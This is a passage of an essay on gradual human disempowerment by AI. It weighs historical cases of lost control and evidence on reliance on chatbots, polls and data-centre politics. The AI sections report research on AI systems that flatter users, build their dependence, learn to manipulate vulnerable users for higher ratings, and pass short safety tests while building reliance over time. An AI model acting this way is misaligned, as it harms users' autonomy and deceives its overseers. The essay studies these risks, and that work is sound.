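Tokelau is a group of three Pacific atolls that had about 1,500 inhabitants at the time of its referendums. Britain made the islands a protectorate in 1889, and New Zealand took over their administration in 1926. In 2006 Tokelauans voted on whether to become a self-governing state in free association with New Zealand, as the Cook Islands had done. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes to pass.

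The proposal received 349 of 581 votes, or 60%. Tokelau voted again in October 2007, about twenty months later, and the proposal received 446 of 692 votes, or just over 64%. It needed 462, so it would have passed if 16 people had voted yes instead of no.

Tokelau is therefore a poor example of people choosing to stay subordinate. Most voters wanted the change both times, but the two-thirds rule kept the arrangement in place. There were respectable reasons for caution, since so few people were deciding a permanent question and many depended on New Zealand's money and citizenship. Most Tokelauans also live in New Zealand and could not vote. But the same rule could keep an arrangement in place where people disliked it. If the imaginary town in the earlier section needed a two-thirds majority to dismiss its AI, it would have to keep the AI even if 60% of residents wanted it gone.

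Tokelauans could still choose self-government after the failed votes, and New Zealand did not punish anyone for voting yes. Tokelau's elected parliament now runs most local affairs, so Tokelauans have gained much of the control the votes offered without changing their legal status.

### Sparta's helots and the Soviet bloc

Sparta conquered the neighbouring region of Messenia in stages, probably between the late eighth and the seventh centuries BC. The conquered people became helots, who farmed the land for Spartan masters and could not leave it. The helots greatly outnumbered the Spartans, who controlled them by terror. According to the Greek writer Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not bring religious guilt. Young Spartans went out at night to murder the strongest helots.

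According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, the Spartans invited the helots to put forward those who had served Sparta best in war, and promised to free them. The Spartans selected about 2,000, who put on garlands and walked around the temples in celebration. They then secretly killed these helots, because they thought the first to claim freedom would be the first to rebel.

Messenian helots rebelled, most seriously after an earthquake in about 464 BC, when they held out on a mountain for years. They became free in 369 BC, after roughly three centuries of coercion, when a Theban army that had beaten the Spartans in battle invaded and founded a Messenian city.

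The helots also complicate David Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed. Sparta could not have fed its citizens or trained its army without them. This dependence made the Spartans afraid of losing helot labour, and the fear led to more violence. Rulers who depend on people have a reason to bargain with them, but may terrorise them instead.

The Soviet Union controlled much of Eastern Europe for about 45 years after the Second World War. People there also tried repeatedly to loosen that control. Soviet forces crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop its government's reforms. In 1981 Poland's own government imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. The region's pro-Soviet governments collapsed in 1989, after Moscow had stopped using its army to rescue them.

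This fits the prediction that a coerced loss of control should end when the force behind it weakens. The Spartan and Soviet cases differ mainly in how long their rulers stayed both able and willing to use violence.

### Why these cases cannot settle the question

| Case | Evidence of consent | Approximate length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Popular support, fear of civil war, earlier killings of opponents | 500 years in the West | Military collapse, with no return to the Republic |
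| Denmark | Clergy and burghers partly in favour, nobles under pressure, peasants without a say | 188 years | Revolutions abroad, a new king and a peaceful march |
| Massachusetts women | Some organised in favour of exclusion, most silent | 140 years from the state's constitution | War and a national amendment |
| Swiss women | Most silent, a large minority petitioned | 123 years from the federal constitution | Organised women, liberal opinion and foreign pressure |
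| Tokelau | Majority for self-government, but under two-thirds | Over 130 years | Not ended |
| Messenian helots | Little, with repeated revolts | 300 years | Invasion by Thebes |
| Eastern Europe | Varied, with repeated revolts | 45 years | Moscow's decision not to use force |

If we count only Rome and Denmark as accepted, and Messenia and Eastern Europe as coerced, the accepted losses lasted about 345 years on average and the coerced ones about 170. This is very weak evidence for the durability argument because it rests on only four cases.

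If every loss of a given kind has the same fixed chance of ending each year, one case that lasted 45 years suggests a rate of about 2.2% a year. But by the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 8%, which means a half-life of 8 to more than 1,200 years. With two cases of each kind, one average duration would have to be nearly ten times the other before we could rule out chance. If accepted losses last twice as long, a historian would need about 33 independent, completed cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

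The averages also depend on which cases are chosen. People remember Rome partly because its empire lasted so long, and they tend to forget accepted regimes that soon fell. French voters voted overwhelmingly to make Napoleon III emperor in 1852, and in May 1870 they backed his reformed constitution by about 7.4 million votes to 1.6 million. Prussia captured him in battle that September, and within two days crowds in Paris had helped bring in a republic. His empire had lasted 18 years, less than half as long as Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Replacing Rome with Napoleon III would lower the average for accepted losses to about 103 years, well below the average for coerced ones.

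Even sorting the cases requires judging whether people consented, and historians dispute this for Sparta as well as for Denmark. The historian Richard Talbert has argued that many helots were more submissive than the usual account suggests, while Paul Cartledge has defended the view that they were a constant threat. When Thebes invaded Spartan territory, thousands of helots volunteered to fight for Sparta in return for a promise of freedom. They may have felt some loyalty, or they may have thought this was their best chance of freedom.

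None of these rulers depended entirely on consent or entirely on force. Augustus gave Romans grain and peace but kept soldiers near the city. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had secret police but also provided jobs, cheap housing and promotion for loyal party members. Long-lived regimes probably combine consent and force because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. If so, the historical record may not show which lasts longer alone.

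The records favour people in power. Tacitus warns that the histories of several emperors were "falsified through terror" while they lived and distorted by hatred after they died. As a senator, he also knew much more about what his own class had lost than about what farmers in the provinces thought. The helots left no writing, and Plutarch wrote about them more than four centuries after the Messenians became free. In Denmark, the official who drafted the King's Law wrote that the estates had given up their rights voluntarily and without prompting from the king, who had commissioned the document.

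The campaigns over women's suffrage left the best records, because both sides published their arguments and officials counted the votes. But in Massachusetts, even these records contain almost no information about 96% of the women concerned.

### Patterns that hold despite these limits

Opposition formed even when most people accepted their subordination. About 23,000 Massachusetts women voted for suffrage in 1895, fewer than one in twenty-five of those eligible, but that was enough to sustain a movement for another 25 years. A movement for reversal can start small, as British abolition also did, but it needs some freedom to meet and publish, which suffragists had and helots did not. Rome is the main exception, since hardly anyone seems to have kept working to restore the Republic after the generations that remembered it were gone.

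Outside events helped end nearly all the arrangements that ended, whether or not people had accepted them. Wars freed the Messenians, ended absolute rule in Norway and helped American women. Revolutions and examples abroad affected Denmark and Switzerland. This weakens the claim that accepted losses are much more durable, because a lost war can end accepted and unaccepted arrangements alike. It also gives people under an accepted arrangement a reason to want differently organised societies to exist elsewhere. Swiss women, for example, could point to almost every other country in Europe.

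Coerced rule can also last for centuries, even when the people under it resent it. It took the Messenians about three hundred years to get free, and they needed a foreign army to do it.

Once people tried to regain control, the outcome depended mostly on who held power at that moment and whether they would give it up. The Danish king conceded before the crowd arrived, and Swiss men changed their minds and could put the change into law in a single day's voting. The Roman Senate in AD 41 had centuries of legal authority, but the soldiers in the city obeyed someone else. A parliament that kept the legal right to take back control from an AI, but had no police or army that would follow its orders, would be in much the same position.

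## Do people approve of growing reliant on AI?

Most people in these historical cases inherited their position, and few recorded how they came to accept it. People began relying on AI recently enough for researchers to watch it happen. If the durability argument is right, people should approve of AI more as they come to depend on it, so fewer would want to take control back (step 3).

### How advice can turn into reliance

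A person's reliance on an AI is the share of her decisions that follow its advice or that it makes for her. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how reliance grows when an AI can only talk. Some safety researchers have proposed building such systems because people would always be free to ignore them. Oberman argues that people are free to ignore any single answer but may lose the habit of doing so over long use. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she still wants to go to the same places but could not find the route alone.

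In the model, reliance changes from one round of advice to the next:

e(t+1) = (1 − d) × e(t) + n × (1 − e(t))

Here e(t) is the person's reliance in round t, from 0 to 1, d is how fast reliance fades, and n is how strongly the AI's messages increase it. The first part of the sum is the reliance left over from the previous round, and the second is new reliance, which shrinks as the person has fewer decisions left to hand over.

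Suppose n is 0.10, d is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. She follows the AI in 10% of her decisions after one round and in about 60% after ten. Her reliance levels off at 83%, where the amount she gains each round equals the amount that fades. If the AI then stops building reliance, her reliance takes about 34 rounds to halve, although it took six to rise past that halfway level. The values of n and d are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

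An AI might make users reliant on it because its training rewards approval. In each round of Oberman's model, the AI can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that flatters or engages the user, which makes her more reliant. The less helpful answer gets less approval at first. But Oberman assumes that a reliant user questions answers less and rates them higher, so the AI gets more approval later.

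Whether the AI gains approval overall by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In the paper's main example, a flattering message loses the AI 0.1 units of approval at first and gains it 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. If the session lasts 15 rounds, a flattering first message gains back about 0.097 units, slightly less than it lost. If the session lasts 16, it gains back about 0.102. The AI's best policy is therefore never to build reliance in a 15-round session, but to do so in a 16-round session. If the relationship never ended, the formulas imply that the AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed it in about 47% of her decisions, and give her the most helpful answers from then on.

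The exact switching point depends on the numbers Oberman chose, and the example assumes that reliance doesn't fade during a session but returns to zero between sessions. Wiping an AI's memory might not reset reliance, because the user would keep her habits. But the example shows how an AI could pass a safety test of short conversations and still build reliance over months of use, with no change to its training.

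The user can also lose control without being harmed. Oberman considers an AI that recommends only what the user would have done anyway. Her life goes as it would have without the AI, but if she follows its recommendations 80% of the time and it turns against her, she can count on getting her own way only 20% of the time. Philip Pettit made the same point about a slave with a kind master.

The model leaves out changes in what people want. A person in the model can become 83% reliant on the AI and keep all her original goals, so it cannot show whether people come to prefer dependence. It also treats her ability to manage without the AI as fixed, although Oberman accepts that unused skills decline. Finally, it assumes that approval rises with reliance, which must be established for the durability argument to work.

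### What people ask Claude to do for them

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most evidence on this from real use. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, when they wrote it, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment is hardly an issue, such as routine coding help, and another graded the potential for it in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

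The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. In reality distortion, the conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, as when Claude told users it was "CONFIRMED" that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting its answer. In action distortion, the user hands a personal decision or act over to Claude. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them and came back for more.

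A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what they do afterwards, so these grades measure the potential for harm. Anthropic estimates that severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At the first of those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

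Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They wanted to be told what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer. Anthropic's summary describes people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it. The patterns in the conversations support that description, though Anthropic has an interest in describing its users as willing.

Most people who use Claude keep more control than this. In a separate project, Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers analyse its data, and Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab examined conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated something that affected others or would be hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations they set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude produced.

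It is unclear whether people are becoming more reliant on AI. *Who's in Charge?* also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. However, the increase may reflect changes in who left ratings or in how willing users were to discuss personal problems. Better models also make fewer simple mistakes, so complaints about mistakes may have become a smaller share of the ratings, which would raise the share of other kinds of conversation.

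### Approval in the moment and regret afterwards

Those ratings also show what users thought of the conversations. If people disliked being steered, conversations with more potential for disempowerment should have received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, but *Who's in Charge?* found that they received more. The result changed when a conversation contained signs that the user had actually been disempowered:

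| Kind of distortion | Approval when there was moderate or severe potential | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Above average | Below average |

Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Their ratings were low partly because the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Nobody knows how many other users acted on advice and were pleased, or regretted it and never told Claude. The ratings therefore show that some approval turns into regret, but not how often.

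People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and stayed satisfied, as expected for an unnoticed loss under the durability argument. Someone who regrets sending a message has noticed that something went wrong and may rely on Claude less next time, but someone who wrongly believes her family is spying on her may trust Claude more because it agrees with her.

The researchers suggest that the high ratings may reveal a weakness in training AI on people's short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Wanting to defer is not necessarily a mistake. People leave their taxes to accountants and their treatment to doctors, and many would still do so if they knew everything about the alternatives.

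But a thumbs-up doesn't show that a user approves of losing control to AI. A woman may like Claude's verdict on her boyfriend without wanting an AI to run her relationships. Some heavily dependent users said that they intended to act independently but kept returning to Claude, so their continued use could be mistaken for approval.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent viewed AI more favourably than the others. They typically agreed that much of society would benefit from a future full of chatbots, while the others were typically neutral. Those who considered themselves dependent also tended to disagree that they relied on chatbots too much, and very few thought they couldn't bear to lose them.

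This fits the prediction that dependence and approval go together, but people who already liked AI may have used it more. The dependent users also complained about its effects. One programmer had noticed their coding skills starting to fade, and others said they were learning less at school or turning to AI too quickly when they knew they should do the work themselves. Margondai and colleagues' "preference inversion" requires people to deny or discount such losses, but these users described them.

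The programmer also mentioned "a pressure in the world to move faster", which made working for hours without AI seem a poor use of time. This is closer to accepting reliance on AI than to preferring it. Someone who uses AI only to keep up with colleagues might be glad to stop if the colleagues stopped too.

A better test of whether people endorse their reliance on an AI assistant would be to take it away for a while and then offer it back. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018, paying people to leave it for four weeks. Participants reported slightly higher wellbeing and used Facebook less for weeks after they were free to return, so they had wanted it less than their earlier heavy use indicated. A similar experiment with AI assistants would have to last long enough for people to get past the initial inconvenience and relearn some of what they had stopped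 doing.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Observing ordinary conversations can't show whether flattery causes approval, because people who want agreement may seek it out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal effect directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. The team first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour.

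In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported that people were 28% less willing to repair the relationship when they responded to a hypothetical conflict and 10% less willing when they discussed a conflict in a live chat.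 The same participants trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

These experiments are good evidence that flattery causes approval, because the researchers controlled which AI each person used. They are weaker evidence of dependence, despite the paper's title, because people who say they would use a chatbot again may still be able to manage without it. They also cannot show whether the effect grows or wears off with repeated use.

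In trials with about 3,500 participants, published in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more interested in having AI companions in future. If people also come to want AI in general more while liking it less, reliance could persist without the approval that the durability argument predicts, and disappointed users might be open to change.

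In another 2025 trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. *Who's in Charge?* notes that neither this trial nor Kirk's found any discernible lasting benefit to wellbeing.

Approval can also make people less careful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI that sometimes made mistakes. Participants were less likely to correct the AI if they viewed AI favourably or if doing so took extra effort. This supports the part of the loop in Oberman's model where people who trust an AI check it less. But Bengio and colleagues stress the lack of long-term evidence. Studies of AI companions have produced conflicting results even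 on whether they make people more or less lonely, and nobody has followed users long enough to see whether approval settles, grows or turns into resentment.

### When training rewards changing the user

Developers often train chatbots on people's feedback to teach them to give better answers, but a chatbot can also earn higher ratings by changing the people who rate it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that common training methods can reward an AI for shifting people's preferences in ways those people would not want. If a user wants to learn to cook and an assistant makes her content with ready meals, she may rate it highly from then on because she is easier to please.

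Carroll and colleagues considered eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. For example, an AI that serves the preferences people start with could hold them to goals they have sensibly outgrown, while one that serves the preferences they end up with has a reason to make those preferences easy to satisfy. All eight definitions either permitted undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be of much use. Philosophers face much the same difficulty in judging whether contented people have adapted to their circumstances or learned what they like.

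*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether training could produce this behaviour. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings when manipulated. One model, acting as a therapist, encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Extra safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

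Real users are harder to simulate than this, and companies do not train on ratings alone. But something similar, though milder, happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Many users noticed the flattery and mocked it, which suggests that people object to crude attempts to please them. They may be slower to notice subtle ones, and some have become attached enough to a particular model to campaign for it.

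*Who's in Charge?* tested these incentives more recently by examining a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps train a chatbot to produce them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Anthropic had trained the preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It did not favour disempowering answers as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent them.

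Developers can weaken the incentive to cultivate reliance, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. But it says this will not be enough, because users themselves ask Claude to take over their judgements. A company whose chatbot handed decisions back to users might help them in the long run, but could lose some of them to a competitor whose chatbot simply answered.

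### One person's reliance and a society's control

Someone who sincerely approves of her own reliance on AI may still not want everyone else to become reliant. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar gap with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, American university students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, but they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. Many students whose daily use suggested they approved of TikTok would have preferred a world without it.

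Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI assistants, which are more useful than TikTok for most kinds of work. A similar result would count against step 3 of the durability argument, because millions of apparently satisfied users would have a reason to support a collective change. They would still need a way to bring it about, since anyone who gave up AI on their own would fall behind.

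Personal reliance and a society's loss of control can also occur separately. A country's parliament might still set the rules for AI companies even if its citizens could not find their way home without AI. In another country, automated ministries might make all the important decisions although the citizens never used a chatbot.

When the two do go together, moderate reliance can have large effects if many people use the same system. Suppose voters would otherwise split evenly between two candidates, but one in five follows the advice of a single popular assistant, which recommends the first candidate. The other voters still split evenly, so she wins by 60% to 40%. If those who took advice had used many assistants with differing views, the effects might have cancelled out. How much control a society loses therefore depends on how reliant each person is, who makes the assistants, and how similar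 their advice is.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that before AI systems replace people at work, people who use AI will outcompete those who don't. If the people using AI let it make their value judgements, the economy and culture could increasingly reflect values that nobody had chosen, even while people remained formally in charge. The cases that the paper documents mostly concern romance and family conflict, so its claim about work is still a conjecture.

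Oberman recommends safeguards that an AI's conversations with its user cannot change, such as a fixed limit on how much influence it may have. In his model, such a limit restricts how much more control the user can lose, but it does not undo the results of advice she has already followed. He also notes that his guarantee covers one person and one AI. Across a society, the officials who set and enforce the limit would use AI too, and as they came to rely on AI advice, they might see less reason to keep the limit low.

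## Is a constituency forming against loss of control to AI?

According to step 3 of the durability argument, people who accept a loss of control will not form a group that wants to reverse it. People still have most of the control that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, so opponents of AI are mainly trying to prevent a loss. But if hardly anyone objected now, it would be hard to expect more resistance from people who had lived with AI for decades.

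### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% wanted a slower pace, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

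Respondents in that poll could support human control without giving anything up, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted human control. "Human control" could also mean stopping a rogue AI from hurting people, which is a different worry from a society gradually handing its decisions to AI.

Quinnipiac University did ask about a trade-off in a poll the same week, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Few people seem to want to do without AI altogether, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

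An older Pew Research Center survey, from 2024, came closer to the subject of disempowerment. In it, 55% of Americans wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, and about six in ten felt they had little or none. Many of these people had therefore noticed a loss and wanted it undone, although a survey cannot show whether they could act together.

People's worry has not kept them from using AI. In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll, 60% of adults said they used it to look for information at least some of the time. According to Pew, the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Pew also found that the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

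If approval always grew with reliance, concern should have fallen. But these figures cover the whole population, so heavy users may have grown to like AI more while everyone else grew to like it less. The United States is also unusual. Americans were among the most worried when Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025, while only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited.

### Few voters put AI first

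Worrying about AI is different from voting on it. The share of people who name AI in a poll depends heavily on how many issues they may name. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters had to pick the country's single biggest issue, and only 1% chose AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll that let people name several issues, and about a third included AI.

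| Poll in 2026 | What people were asked about | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest or second biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| AP-NORC, October | Most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | "Extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centres) | Iran, 47% |

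The June poll came before the autumn campaign, so interest in AI may have grown, but the format probably explains most of the gap. Many people list AI among their concerns, but almost nobody ranks it first, so a politician who ignores it may annoy a lot of voters but lose few of their votes.

Voters care about losing control to other people. About three in ten named the state of democracy as the top issue on election day in November, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), though they were probably thinking of politicians rather than AI.

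Voters who do put AI first have no obvious party to support. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. One in ten voters had also used AI to decide whom to vote for, or planned to.

### Data centres and the midterms

The largest organised opposition in 2026 was to data centres. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes protesters from Minnesota to New Jersey who complained that the buildings are loud, lower property values and use too much energy and water. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% opposed having a data centre in their community.

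Towns and counties also voted directly on data centres. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, counted 47 local ballot measures to restrict them. Nearly all passed, and 77% of the about 266,000 votes cast favoured restrictions. They write for More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet that supports such limits. Opposition was probably already strong in the places that held these votes.

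Candidates in much bigger races also took up the issue of data centres. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning them. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, a Democrat, won in Wisconsin after opposing a moratorium and then supporting one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

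AI companies and investors also put money into these races, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline". Graham had received $4.5 million in AI money, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Public First, a rival group, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

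But many Republicans would have lost anyway. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that a month before the election, only 30% of Americans approved of President Trump and Democrats led by eight points among registered voters. Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favouring AI, but that means little without knowing how many Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

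Most of the objections were about money, water and work. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption" and that voters had watched developers get tax breaks while their own electricity bills rose. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for agriculture commissioner in Texas, heard from ranchers afraid of running out of water. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

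An AI company could answer many of these complaints without giving up any control, by paying for its own electricity, using less water and compensating the neighbours. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. People who would be satisfied by a lower bill resemble the activists David Duvenaud imagines, who lobby for bigger government payments and leave control to others.

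Some of the demands do concern control. Crowley is considering a rule that a community must support a data centre before anyone can build it. Residents who won that right because of their water bills would still have it if they later objected to AI for other reasons. Swiss women's organisations similarly gained momentum in the 1950s from a dispute over civil protection duties.

A local veto has a limited effect on AI, however. Residents who block a data centre can still use chatbots that run in another state, and so can their employers and government. Vetoes would slow the handover of control only if so many places blocked data centres that companies ran short of computing power.

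### Campaigners and resignations

Smaller groups object to losing control itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October 2026 even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

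Some employees have left AI companies in protest or unease. Mrinank Sharma, first author of *Who's in Charge?*, led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In a resignation letter that spread widely online, he warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and several other crises, and mentioned his work on how AI assistants could distort people's humanity. The same week, the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in *The New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could exploit what users had confided to it. Both worried about influence over people, which few of the data centre protesters mentioned.

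Gene Sharp listed expertise among the things a ruler loses when people stop cooperating. One researcher's departure does little harm to a company that can hire a replacement, and even less if AI can do the work. The departures probably had more effect by drawing attention to the problem.

Users can also withdraw cooperation. In early 2026 a boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first over an OpenAI executive's political donations and later over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Many people left ChatGPT but still relied on AI, because they switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

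These groups are far smaller than the crowds concerned about electricity bills. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to its readers, most of whom had probably not heard of it before.

### The users who fought to keep GPT-4o

Other people organised to keep an AI they depended on. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose flattery had caused trouble that April. Many users complained on Reddit and on X, where they used the slogan "keep4o". One told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within about a day, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

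On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and protesters flooded the live chat during one of Altman's interviews. OpenAI retired the model on the announced date anyway, and ordinary subscribers could no longer select it.

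Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and found that their usual methods no longer gave the same results. Others had lost what they described as a friend or companion. Lai found that losing the choice so abruptly helped turn these private complaints into a collective demand for a right to choose.

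The protesters therefore wanted control over which AI they used. That control would not have made them less reliant on AI, and the people who most wanted GPT-4o back were often those who relied on it most. They fit step 3 of the durability argument, which says that an accepted arrangement can create its own defenders. They also organised fast, winning a concession in a day, whereas the Boston women who opposed their own right to vote formed their committee decades after the suffrage movement began.

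Their defeat six months later is harder to interpret. It shows that a company can withdraw an AI people are attached to, so a government might be able to as well. But the users lost because a company made the decision, and they had no vote on it, no contract to enforce and no regulator to appeal to. In Philip Pettit's terms, OpenAI could remove the option at will, even during the months when it chose not to.

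Retiring GPT-4o was also an easy decision for OpenAI because few people still used the model, newer ones could do the same work, and families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. If a government tried to take back decisions from an AI that most voters consulted every day, the AI's defenders could be a majority.

### Measures of human influence

People can organise against a loss of control only if they know about it. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring human influence on the economy, culture and government so that a gradual loss would be visible. Some of these measurements already exist, mostly because researchers or officials collect them for other reasons.

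| Area | Measures they proposed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI makes; spending by AI without supervision | Labour's share of income and surveys of how many firms use AI |
| Culture | The share of popular material that AI produces; how far people depend on AI socially | Estimates of AI-written text online, and studies of chatbot conversations |
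| Government | AI's role in law, policy and security; whether laws are still simple enough for people to follow; whether voting still changes outcomes | Counts of the length and complexity of laws, and incomplete public registers of government algorithms |

No country publishes a regular index that combines these measures, and some of them would be hard to interpret. For example, a count of what AI produces can exaggerate its influence on what people read. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles on the web, but found that people had still written most of the articles appearing in Google's search results.

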